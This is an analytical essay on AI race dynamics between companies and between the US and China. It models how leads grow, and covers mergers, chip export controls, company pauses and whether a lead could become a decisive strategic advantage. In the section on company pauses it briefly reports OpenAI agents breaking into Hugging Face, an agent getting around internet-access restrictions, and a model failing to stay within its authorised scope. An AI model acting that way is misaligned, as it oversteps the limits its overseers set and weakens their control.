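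Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The stronger policy, full-stack denial, combines tight controls on advanced chips with measures that make it harder for the leader to build data centres and learn from deployment. In its strongest form, it prevented 92.8% of the hundredfold gaps that didn't involve self-improving technology, but only 11.5% of those that did. A milder policy, which restricts the leader's access to other countries' markets, prevented 19.3% and 0.8% respectively, even at full strength. When the follower acted earlier, strong full-stack denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps that involved self-improvement.

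### Why these shares are not probabilities

The 96% depends heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λ. Sytsma drew λ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of draws assumed self-reinforcing technology from the start. In this model a positive λ always leads to divergence, because a larger gap of one kind never shrinks a gap of another kind. So at most 37.5% of runs could have converged, and more than half of those did.

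It is more informative to look separately at runs with a positive and a negative λ. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs must have had a positive λ, and 1,942 of them, or 78%, reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 82 did, which is 5%. A reader who disagrees with Sytsma about how likely a positive λ is can combine these two rates differently:

| Assumed chance that λ is above 0 | Chance of a hundredfold gap | Share of those gaps involving self-improvement |
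|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 61% |
| 25% | 24% | 83% |
| 50% | 42% | 93% |
| 62.5%, as in the simulations | 51% | 96% |

These numbers still depend on all of Sytsma's other assumptions, including that positive values of λ are spread evenly up to 0.5. Sytsma derived that limit from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automated research would speed up software progress, assuming for simplicity that half of the progress matters for the economy and that a quarter of the speed-up lasts as an advantage over the follower. Under these assumptions, the leader's advantage grows by about 0.5 a year.

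But a fixed addition of 0.5 a year belongs in φ, because λ is multiplied by the existing gap. A λ of 0.5 adds 0.5 a year only when the gap is 1, meaning the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good. It adds less when the gap is smaller and more when the gap is larger, so the simulations may make self-improvement too weak at first and much too strong later.

They also keep λ constant for 20 years. With λ at 0.5, a technology gap of 0.25 would grow to about 5,500 in that time, even without the other feedbacks. Since the gap is a logarithm, the leader's technology would be better by a factor with more than 2,000 digits. Nothing in the model prevents this, although software and hardware both have limits. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, fewer runs would diverge, and in those that did, the gap would level off at some very high value.

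The result for denial measures depends on a similar choice. The strongest version lowers λ by 0.06, so a λ of 0.3 falls only to 0.24 and the gap keeps growing. This brings λ to zero or below only if it started at 0.06 or less, and such values make up 12% of the positive range. The success rate of 11.5% therefore shows that modest measures cannot stop strong self-improvement, though stronger ones might. The 92.8% figure comes from only about 80 runs, and in some of those the policy may only have delayed the hundredfold gap until after year 20.

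Finally, Sytsma drew each parameter independently. But a leader that deploys its AI widely gives rivals more to study, so more learning from deployment would tend to come with faster diffusion. Drawing the two separately produces some runs in which the leader learns a great deal from deployment while the follower learns almost nothing from the leader.

Sytsma presents the results as patterns under uncertainty and warns against reading them as forecasts. The best-supported finding is that an economic lead can grow without self-improving AI but rarely becomes enormous within 20 years under these assumptions.

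### From blocs to companies

These results are hard to apply to AI companies because companies are funded differently from the blocs in the model. In the model, the richer bloc buys more hardware because it has more income. A company whose investors believe in it can spend much more than it earns, as Anthropic did in early 2025. Similarly, a follower with a rich parent company can keep buying chips even if the leader has far more customers, so reinvesting income does less to widen the leader's advantage.

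Rival companies in the same country can also learn from each other more easily than blocs can, because they hire each other's staff and buy from the same chip makers. λ is therefore probably lower between two American companies than between two blocs. Leads between companies are also only weeks or months long, whereas hundredfold gaps took about ten years to appear on average, even with self-improving technology.

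The model also leaves out trade in AI between the blocs, so the leader never has to decide whether to sell to the follower. Sytsma mentions that such sales could widen or narrow the gap. Buying the leader's AI might make the follower more productive but also give it less reason to develop its own.

The technology equation can still help a company to compare selling with withholding. Selling creates a deployment gap, which adds β × Δz to the growth of its lead. It also lets rivals learn faster, which subtracts some amount e × Δx, where e is the extra diffusion that selling causes. Leaving aside the income, selling helps the lead if

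β × Δz > e × Δx

Suppose, using invented values, that β is 0.2, the deployment gap is 0.3 and e is 0.15. The left side is then 0.06, so selling helps as long as the technology gap is below 0.4, meaning the leader's technology is less than about 50% better than its rival's. If the gap is larger, the leader loses more through imitation than it gains from experience. Income from sales raises this threshold, and patient funders lower it by making that income less important.

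A company that is almost level with its nearest rival has few secrets that the rival lacks, so it loses little by selling. Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly in this position in August 2026, and both were selling nearly everything they had. A company would have the strongest reason to withhold its models if it had just made a large advance or automated its research, provided it had enough money in the bank.

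## Nationalisation, mergers, export controls and pauses

Governments can change a lead by changing how fast either side moves. Merging a country's projects should speed up the leader, and keeping chips from a foreign rival slows the rival down. A pause slows the side that pauses. Let L be the lead at the start, in months of progress at the old pace, and let a and b be the new paces of leader and rival, as multiples of the old one. After t months,

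lead = L + (a − b) × t

Dividing the result by b turns it into time.

A merger also changes who the nearest rival is. In August 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were about three weeks apart, and the best Chinese model was more than four months behind. If the United States had merged its frontier companies that month, the frontrunner's lead over its nearest rival would have grown from about three weeks to more than four months without any progress in AI.

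### What pooled compute adds

Suppose a project has a quarter of its country's AI compute and leads a foreign rival by six months. The government then gives it the other three quarters. If the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of compute, quadrupling the project's compute doubles its pace. Over the next year, the project makes as much progress as it would have made in 24 months at the old pace, while the rival makes 12 months of progress, so the lead grows to 6 + 24 − 12 = 18 months.

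Real mergers are slower. Suppose the new project spends its first six months at half its old pace, while teams move and agree on a single code base. It makes three months of progress in that time, so its lead falls from six months to three. Then the doubled pace takes effect. The lead is back to six months nine months after the merger, and reaches nine months by the end of the year.

The rival may merge its own projects too. If it also has a quarter of its country's compute, as assumed in the table, its pace doubles as well.

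| What happens | Leader's progress in a year | Rival's progress in a year | Lead in months of progress | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody merges | 12 months | 12 months | 6 | 6 months |
| Only the leader merges, at once | 24 | 12 | 18 | 18 months |
| Only the leader merges, after six months at half speed | 15 | 12 | 9 | 9 months |
| Both merge at once | 24 | 24 | 6 | 3 months |
| The leader loses six months, and the rival merges at once | 15 | 24 | Rival ahead by 3 | Rival ahead by 1.5 months |

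With the current distribution of chips, mergers on both sides might not help the United States. AI Futures Project estimates that OpenAI has roughly five to ten times DeepSeek's compute, but that the United States has only five times China's. If each country put all its compute into one project, the US project would have five times as much as the Chinese one, which is the low end of the current range for OpenAI and DeepSeek.

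The example also assumes that a project's pace depends on its own compute, which is most plausible once AI does much of the research. Under ordinary progress with shared algorithms, quadrupling the leader's compute adds a one-time ln 4 ÷ ln 15 = 0.51 years, or about six months, to its lead. The lead would grow from six months to twelve and stay there as long as the compute ratio stayed the same.

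Even the fourfold increase may be an overestimate, because many of the absorbed chips serve customers. The merged project would have to stop serving those customers to use the chips for research.

On the other hand, a merger pools secrets. If Kokotajlo's ten hoarding projects merged and none of their secrets overlapped, they could use 1,910 ideas, compared with 1,100 for the leader alone. Companies that hire each other's staff probably have many of the same secrets, so the real gain would be smaller.

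### The case for a state project and the case against it

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a state project in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the American government to be running some kind of project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most mental work as well as people) by 2027 or 2028. He thought the government would probably work with the leading laboratories and cloud companies in a joint effort, as it does with defence contractors. He argued that a start-up could not protect such a system from foreign intelligence services and should not decide on its own how to use it.

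He also wanted a long lead for safety. A project one or two years ahead can slow down at the most dangerous stage to check its systems, but a lead of one or two months is hardly long enough to do this without losing first place.

A state could afford such a project even without customers. Anthropic's running costs are about $34 billion a year, roughly 4% of an American defence budget of some $900 billion.

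In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson agree that pooling compute would speed up American development, but they doubt that it would lengthen the lead over China. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic, and having fewer projects might reduce innovation. China might respond by centralising too, perhaps faster and more efficiently. It might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

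They find the effect on security just as unclear. A single project has fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best defences. But it would be a more valuable target, so it might face earlier and more serious attacks. A very large project might also have more staff and buildings to guard than several small ones combined. The government could also provide or require strong security at several companies without merging them.

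Their most direct reply to Aschenbrenner is that if a government centralises AI development to beat China, it may find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment, even if centralising has given it a longer lead and so more time to pause.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude, very tentatively, that centralising development in a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. No competitor would have the expertise and the motive to expose abuses, and the project would have no commercial reason to give the rest of the world access to its best systems. They say their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, below 10%, is lower than many others'. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher could accept the rest of their analysis and still prefer a single project, provided it would use its lead to slow down.

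They also reject the claim that centralisation is inevitable. Rising costs suggest there will be fewer projects, but not necessarily only one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, for example, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. A government can also limit the leader without taking it over. They suggest, for example, requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, this rule would keep rivals no more than about ten months behind. If automated research made effective compute grow tenfold every month, they would be no more than a month behind.

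### The mergers in *AI 2027*

In the *AI 2027* scenario, China and the United States both merge AI projects, though the American merger happens in only one of the two endings. China does so first, in mid-2026, when its leaders nationalise AI research, gather the best researchers around DeepCent and send most new chips to one enormous site. This doesn't close the gap, because China has only about 12% of the world's AI compute to pool, and DeepCent gets close only after it steals Agent-2.

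In the ending where OpenBrain slows down to build safer systems, the American government uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing companies and have most of their compute sold to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%.

Under the square-root rule, that would make OpenBrain about 1.6 times as fast as before. If DeepCent still had a tenth of the world's compute, OpenBrain would progress 2.2 times as fast as DeepCent. It could then give up more than half of its compute-driven progress to work on safety without its lead shrinking. The government in the scenario also transfers chips without combining six companies' staff, which avoids much of the reorganisation that delayed the merged project by nine months in the example above. A real government would first have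 to deal with the companies' customers and lawyers, and might lose some of that time anyway.

### Export controls as a test

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that some experts then thought American technology was at least three years ahead. It says the lead had seemingly shrunk to weeks by July 2026, after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. Epoch AI's index instead put Moonshot's Kimi K3 more than four months behind. Even so, the lead shrank from years to months while the controls were in force.

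This doesn't show that the controls failed, because Chinese companies might have caught up completely without them. The controls also had a large gap for most of that time, because a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent one abroad. American officials had said that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, since the provider shipped nothing to the customer, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

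#### The rule on rented chips

BIS (2026), the export control bureau of the US Commerce Department, announced a rule against such arrangements on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to give a Chinese-headquartered company more than a certain amount of computing power from controlled American chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the threshold also applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, so a company can't avoid it by splitting a job between them. Shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, with some exceptions.

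The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips of similar raw speed to train V3, the model on which it built R1. A developer could therefore still rent enough chips for experiments, but not enough to train a new flagship model.

Reuters reported the first signs of an effect in late November. Its story in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cites unnamed sources who said Z.ai (also called Zhipu) had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship. One source said the new rule could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot, which trains mostly on rented foreign chips, expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it lost all overseas access.

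Reduced access to chips, which Tom's Hardware blamed for Z.ai's delay, is unlikely to be the main cause so far. The US rule on overseas computing had been in force for about a week, and VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. Reuters' source blamed the delay up to then partly on better defences against distillation. The rule's effect should show up in models due in 2027, such as Moonshot's Kimi K4, which one source expected around the middle of the year.

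The size of that effect depends on how many chips Chinese developers can still add. For example, suppose a follower starts five months behind a leader whose compute grows fivefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency triples each year for both. If the follower gets no new chips, its pace falls to 0.41 of the leader's (ln 3 ÷ ln 15), and after a year it is 12 months behind. If its compute still doubles each year, its pace is 0.66 of the leader's, and it ends the year about nine months behind. The nine-month lag that Tom's Hardware projected is therefore plausible, but it would take most of a year of fairly effective controls.

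The rule's effect will depend as much on enforcement as on its wording. Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, but it was also seeking more computing power in Europe. The rule covers European data centres too, so the outcome there depends on whether operators find out who their customers are and whether BIS grants licences.

#### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

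The main objection to chip controls is that they give Chinese developers a reason to stop depending on American chips. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's Ascend processors and rewriting its software to run on them, and Z.ai is also working with Huawei. If these companies succeed, later controls will affect them much less.

Huawei's chips are still far behind Nvidia's. According to Tom's Hardware, the upcoming Ascend 950DT does 2 quadrillion calculations a second at low precision, while Nvidia's Rubin does 35 to 50 quadrillion, depending on the task. Matching one Rubin's raw speed would take about 17 to 25 of Huawei's chips. A large cluster of slower chips needs more power, and more of its parts can fail during a long training run. However, Rubin has only twice as much memory, and some tasks depend more on memory than on speed.

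Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain such runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said the real test would be how well models trained entirely on Chinese chips perform. He expects the gap to widen in the near term and China's industry to become harder to cut off later.

In August 2026, DeepSeek's best model was six to eight months behind, compared with four to five for Moonshot, which relied more on rented Nvidia chips. This difference would make sense if switching to Huawei chips slows developers down, but it isn't conclusive. DeepSeek has little compute of any kind, and Triolo says that developers less dependent on foreign data centres still train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. For now, export controls probably add months to an American lead, though this effect may shrink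 as Chinese chips improve.

### Spending a lead on a pause

If a leader stops completely and a rival continues at its usual pace, a six-month lead is gone after six months. If the leader only halves its pace, the lead lasts a year. In both cases the leader reaches its next milestone six months late, so a project that delays a milestone by more than its lead lets the rival get there first.

If the leader pauses, a rival that copies its releases may slow down too, because it has nothing new to imitate. If the rival's pace halves, a six-month lead lasts through a complete twelve-month halt. This applies more to developers that depend on distillation than to close competitors with strong research of their own.

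#### What the companies stopped

In August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, OpenAI paused other training and testing in which its most capable models could use software tools, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access.

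OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Shelving a finished model shortens a company's visible lead but not necessarily its true lead, because the company may still use the model internally. However, a model that exceeds its authority is also risky to use for research, so OpenAI may have lost some of the internal help it expected from GPT-6.1 Astra.

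Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, for its next model from November to January so it could improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay of at least six weeks. He called it "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

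If Anthropic had stopped all its work for six weeks, OpenAI could have gone from three weeks behind to three weeks ahead. But Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, and the delayed run can use whatever the researchers discover before it starts. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low.

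Anthropic also began an experiment that may cost it more. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make later models more capable. Lifland gives these median delays for such waiting periods, if a company or law applied them throughout a takeoff:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
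|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

If OpenAI did not adopt the same rule, the 14-day period could set Anthropic back two to four weeks, about its whole lead in August. A short delay in using AI for research can therefore shrink a lead more than a longer delay to one training run.

The dates above don't account for staff transfers. Mynavi News (2026), a Japanese outlet, reports that Anthropic transferred dozens of technical employees from training and related teams to safety and other work, and was moving more than a hundred others. If these employees stay in their new roles, capability research may remain slower after January.

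Outsiders can't verify much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when the run begins. But in October, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus and warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". A false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. The Tech Trenches post also quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic likely lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June.

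#### Who would have to join

Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days at every American frontier company. Because the rule would apply to all of them, it would largely preserve their order, but it would shrink their lead over China. The best Chinese models trail by four to seven months, and a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up between half and all of that lead. If chip controls lengthened the Chinese lag to nine months, they would offset much of the delay.

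The American lead is too short to cover the extra year or two that Amodei has called for. A one-year American slowdown would leave the best Chinese developers five to eight months ahead if they continued at their usual pace. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants democratic governments to regulate the pace and the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

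Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is far too short to allow that. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. He would have American companies resume only if China refused, and then as slowly as they could without losing the race.

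Hadshar and Davidson also disagree with Lifland about when to use the lead. They think a pause is especially valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence, when researchers could study the systems that pose the danger, which favours saving the lead for that stage. But theft or a rival's discovery can erase a lead before anyone uses it, and negotiations with China could take longer than that stage lasts. Lifland's early pause makes more sense if a deal is achievable; otherwise, it makes more sense to save the lead.

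Competition could also prevent an American agreement. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while OpenAI and Anthropic were holding models back. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford to comply with such rules and start-ups can't. This objection is weaker against a rule that covers only the few companies at the frontier, though the fixed costs would still burden the smaller ones more.

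### How far state control has gone

By early December 2026, the American government had much more control over where chips went than over the projects that used them. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). They agreed to internal controls and outside audits, but the accord is voluntary. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, found "no new laws, no real enforcement" eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing.

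Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that it will not act as a research laboratory, which makes it look less like the start of a state project. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that its first task is to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's proper role. The report is due within 120 days, at the start of February 2027. Clayton's remark that "the risk of not being first is high" suggests that he won't readily recommend a pause.

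In June, Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). A minority stake would give the government some influence and a share of the profits, but it would leave the companies' leads roughly unchanged because it would not pool their chips or research. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argued for full nationalisation, while R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposed political control of the technology altogether.

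Some company leaders have at least discussed a merger. Inc. Russia, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described three possible futures to his staff. One was an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. Another was a joint organisation like CERN, the European physics laboratory. It would unite or oversee the large AI laboratories and supply models to member countries. In the third, which Altman reportedly mentioned only for completeness, a single developer with self-improving AI would become so rich that it left no computing power for anyone else.

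The government has still shown that it can interrupt a leading company's work without owning the company. According to the same report, the government placed export restrictions on Anthropic in June because of possible vulnerabilities in its Fable model, and Anthropic temporarily closed access to the model. Officials could use similar powers again with little warning. But they have not combined any frontier projects or moved one company's chips to another, so an estimate of today's leads should still treat the American companies as separate.

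## How large a lead would be decisive

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient for complete world domination. His definition doesn't specify how large a lead that requires, in months or index points. In a 2019 essay, Kokotajlo tries to derive a number from military history.

### Thirty years ahead

Kokotajlo argues that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have taken over the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. He expresses this in Elo ratings, which chess players use to turn a difference in points into a chance of winning. If the stronger player is d points ahead, then

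chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400))

A 400-point Elo lead gives ten-to-one odds of winning, or about a 91% chance, and an 800-point lead gives hundred-to-one odds. Kokotajlo guesses that Germany was about 400 points stronger than Poland in 1939. He puts the Axis powers of 1941 about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which would have given them a 15% chance of winning. He also thinks the Germany of 1939 was probably about 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910. These estimates only restate his judgement of who would have won, because unlike chess ratings, they aren't calculated from the results of many games.

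His evidence comes mostly from ships and aircraft. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer ships made those steamships obsolete a decade or so later. By "obsolete" he means roughly that one new ship could defeat the old ships combined. He thinks only ammunition would limit the newer side in a dogfight between planes built 30 years apart. He adds that any great power of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted.

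If progress becomes s times as fast as in the industrial era, he expects the necessary lead to shrink in proportion:

lead needed = 30 years ÷ s

By this rule, a decisive lead is three years at 10 times the industrial pace and 3.6 months at 100 times. The best Chinese models trail by four to seven months, a gap that would become decisive at about 50 to 90 times the industrial pace. The three-week gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2026 would become decisive only at about 520 times.

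These speeds refer to technology in general, including weapons, so faster progress in AI alone would not be enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century of technological progress in a decade "seems likely" if nobody agrees to slow down. At that tenfold speed-up, Kokotajlo's rule requires a lead five to nine times as long as China's current lag.

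### Winning battles and controlling countries

A critic of the essay doubted that the Germany of 1939 could have conquered the world of 1910. In the critic's view, Germany had too little fuel and ammunition in reserve to complete the conquest, and the industry of 1910 could not have made enough fuel and steel to keep its army moving. The critic also argued that Tsarist Russia could not have sold Germany the goods that the Soviet Union supplied until 1941. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would either have overrun western Europe before its economy collapsed or have reorganised its economy within a year or two. When the critic pressed him about fuel, Kokotajlo conceded that the critic might be right.

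If a project's AI designed weapons that needed materials or machines no supplier could yet make, the project would first have to build the industries to produce them, as would someone who took modern weapon designs back in time. The project would also depend on foreign suppliers that could refuse to sell to it.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate what a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can do. The American-led coalition destroyed Iraq's army, the fourth largest in the world, in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improves itself very quickly.

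This supports Kokotajlo's estimate for battles, but conquering the world would also mean controlling it afterwards. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that the United States had unquestionable technological superiority in Vietnam and against the Taliban, but lost both wars.

Advanced AI might change this by supplying the police and administrators that occupiers are usually short of. Aschenbrenner imagines millions of robotic police officers that never disobey. A leader that had them would need less local cooperation than the United States did in Afghanistan, but it would have to build and deploy them before its rivals caught up.

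### Whether power follows months or capability

Kokotajlo stated his threshold in years but left open whether power depends on the lead in time or the lead in ideas. When a commenter on his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* suggested the lead in ideas, he answered "Maybe" and called his own model "a bit janky". He thought a better model would probably tie power to the lead in ideas. Historical data could support such a model by showing that the number of years needed for dominance had fallen as fast as the yearly output of ideas had risen.

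The two thresholds are equivalent when progress moves at a steady pace. Three years at ten times the old pace bring as much progress as 30 years used to, so Kokotajlo's rule requires a fixed lead in capability. Whether a takeoff brings the leader closer to that threshold depends on what speeds up progress. The table starts with a leader six months ahead and applies the earlier results for leads in time and capability.

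| Source of the speed-up | Lead in time | Capability lead, in years of progress at the old pace | When the capability lead reaches 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool that makes every project ten times as fast on the same day | 18 days | 0.5 | Never, however fast the tool |
| Each project's own AI, which makes it ten times as fast | 6 months | 5 | At a 60-fold speed-up |
| One discovery worth ten years, which the follower repeats after six months | 6 months | 10.5 | With a discovery worth 29.5 years |

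When projects share a tool, the leader's actual lead and the lead it needs to dominate both shrink tenfold, so it is no closer to dominance than before. This is the strongest argument against a decisive advantage in a gradual takeoff. The argument fails if most of the acceleration comes from AI that each project has to build for itself.

A lead large enough in capability to win is decisive only if it also lasts long enough for the leader to use it. If the leader needs six months to turn a discovery into a usable weapon but is only 18 days ahead, the follower will have the same discovery long before the weapon is ready.

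### Research, factories and defences

The time needed to act depends on what the leader has to build. It could use a better hacking tool within days, but new missiles need factories, and soldiers need training. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even the most brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. In the Gulf War, the coalition took more than five months to assemble its forces and then bombed Iraq for over five weeks before the ground attack. A project with a four-month lead would lose that lead before such a campaign began.

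Suppose the leader designs a new missile interceptor, a rival has the same design four months later, and each needs two years to build a factory that makes 1,000 interceptors a month. The leader will have 4,000 interceptors when the rival makes its first, whether research runs at its old pace or a hundred times faster. Faster research would improve the leader's next design, but that design would also need production lines.

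HMS *Dreadnought*, which Kokotajlo mentions, shows the same limit. Britain put the ship into service in December 1906, and Germany's first comparable battleship followed in October 1909. During those three years, Britain could build only a handful of such ships, and none could occupy a country. Germany had the shipyards to switch to the new type, so the two countries began a new arms race.

A short lead would matter more if factories could rapidly build more factories. If both sides expand at the same rate, with the follower starting later, then

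leader's output ÷ follower's output = 2^(lead in time ÷ doubling time)

With a four-month lead, the leader produces 26% more than the follower if output doubles every year, and 16 times as much if it doubles every month. Aschenbrenner expects robots to make economies grow by tens of percent a year and the leader's economy to become far larger than its rivals' within a decade. But at 30% annual growth, a two-year lead would make the leader's economy only about 1.7 times as large as that of an otherwise equal follower growing at the same rate. His prediction would hold only if growth were much faster or the follower failed to automate at all.

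Winter-Levy argues that a dangerous period begins if AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. He expects armies to adopt new technology slowly, because they have to test it, change their doctrine and reorganise their bureaucracies. But rivals can respond only to what they notice. They would see a country filling the oceans with sensors or building huge missile defences, though they might not notice an AI finding new patterns in intelligence the country had already collected.

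### What nuclear weapons change

Even a large lead may not let a state coerce a rival that has nuclear weapons. Deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the threat of nuclear escalation limits what the United States can make Russia do.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", with which a state could subdue adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", with which it could upend the nuclear balance and control its rivals' fate. Only a strategic monopoly clearly meets Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage only if it caused an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in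 military capability and undermined nuclear deterrents. If AI spread gradually through economies, as industrial technology did, the leading state would not necessarily gain such an advantage.

According to Lalwani, a state could defeat a rival's second strike by destroying the rival's whole arsenal at once, disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or building defences that stop the surviving missiles. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do all three. He imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that sabotage nuclear forces, and factories that make thousands of interceptors for every missile.

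The attacker would have to be almost perfect. Suppose a rival has 300 nuclear weapons and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying them all is about 5% (0.99^300), and on average three survive. To have a 97% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.99% chance of destroying each one. In practice the errors would not be independent, since a decoy that fooled the attacker once could fool it many times. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

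*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much a successful first strike must be worth before it pays to attempt one:

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Here π is the chance of success, D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I is the attacker's loss from the strike itself. If I is negligible and D is ten times the value of victory, the attacker needs a 91% chance of success, which a 400-point Elo lead provides. If D is a hundred times the value of victory, the attacker needs a 99% chance, or an 800-point lead. A state could therefore pass Kokotajlo's test for conquest and still have good reason not to attack.

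The paper uses the formula to contrast a nuclear standoff with a race to AGI, assuming that the loser of the race has no credible way to strike back. But if the loser's submarines and missiles survive the leader's breakthrough, the loser can still credibly strike back, and the formula still applies.

No state could rehearse such a strike, so the malware would have to work the first time against networks the attacker had seen only in part. Probing those networks beforehand could look like the start of a war. Even cutting a government off from its forces might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which may order a nuclear response if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system to retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed its leadership.

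Defenders also have cheap countermeasures, such as hiding mobile launchers under netting, moving them more often, building decoys, or playing recordings of submarines underwater. Rendall and colleagues report that political scientist James Fearon thinks even superintelligence would struggle to overcome such measures. Fearon's essay on the subject, "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", appears in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

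Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could nevertheless undermine deterrence. The Cold War offers some support for this. Winter-Levy says the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because the submarines had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But the Navy never came close to being able to destroy them all at once.

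He also cites Tom Stefanick's estimate that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least 20 more years. That would be less reassuring in a fast takeoff, because if research ran 40 times as fast, a leader six months ahead would have an extra 20 years' worth of progress. The leader would still have to build and place sensors to find the submarines, and the defender could use its own progress to hide them better.

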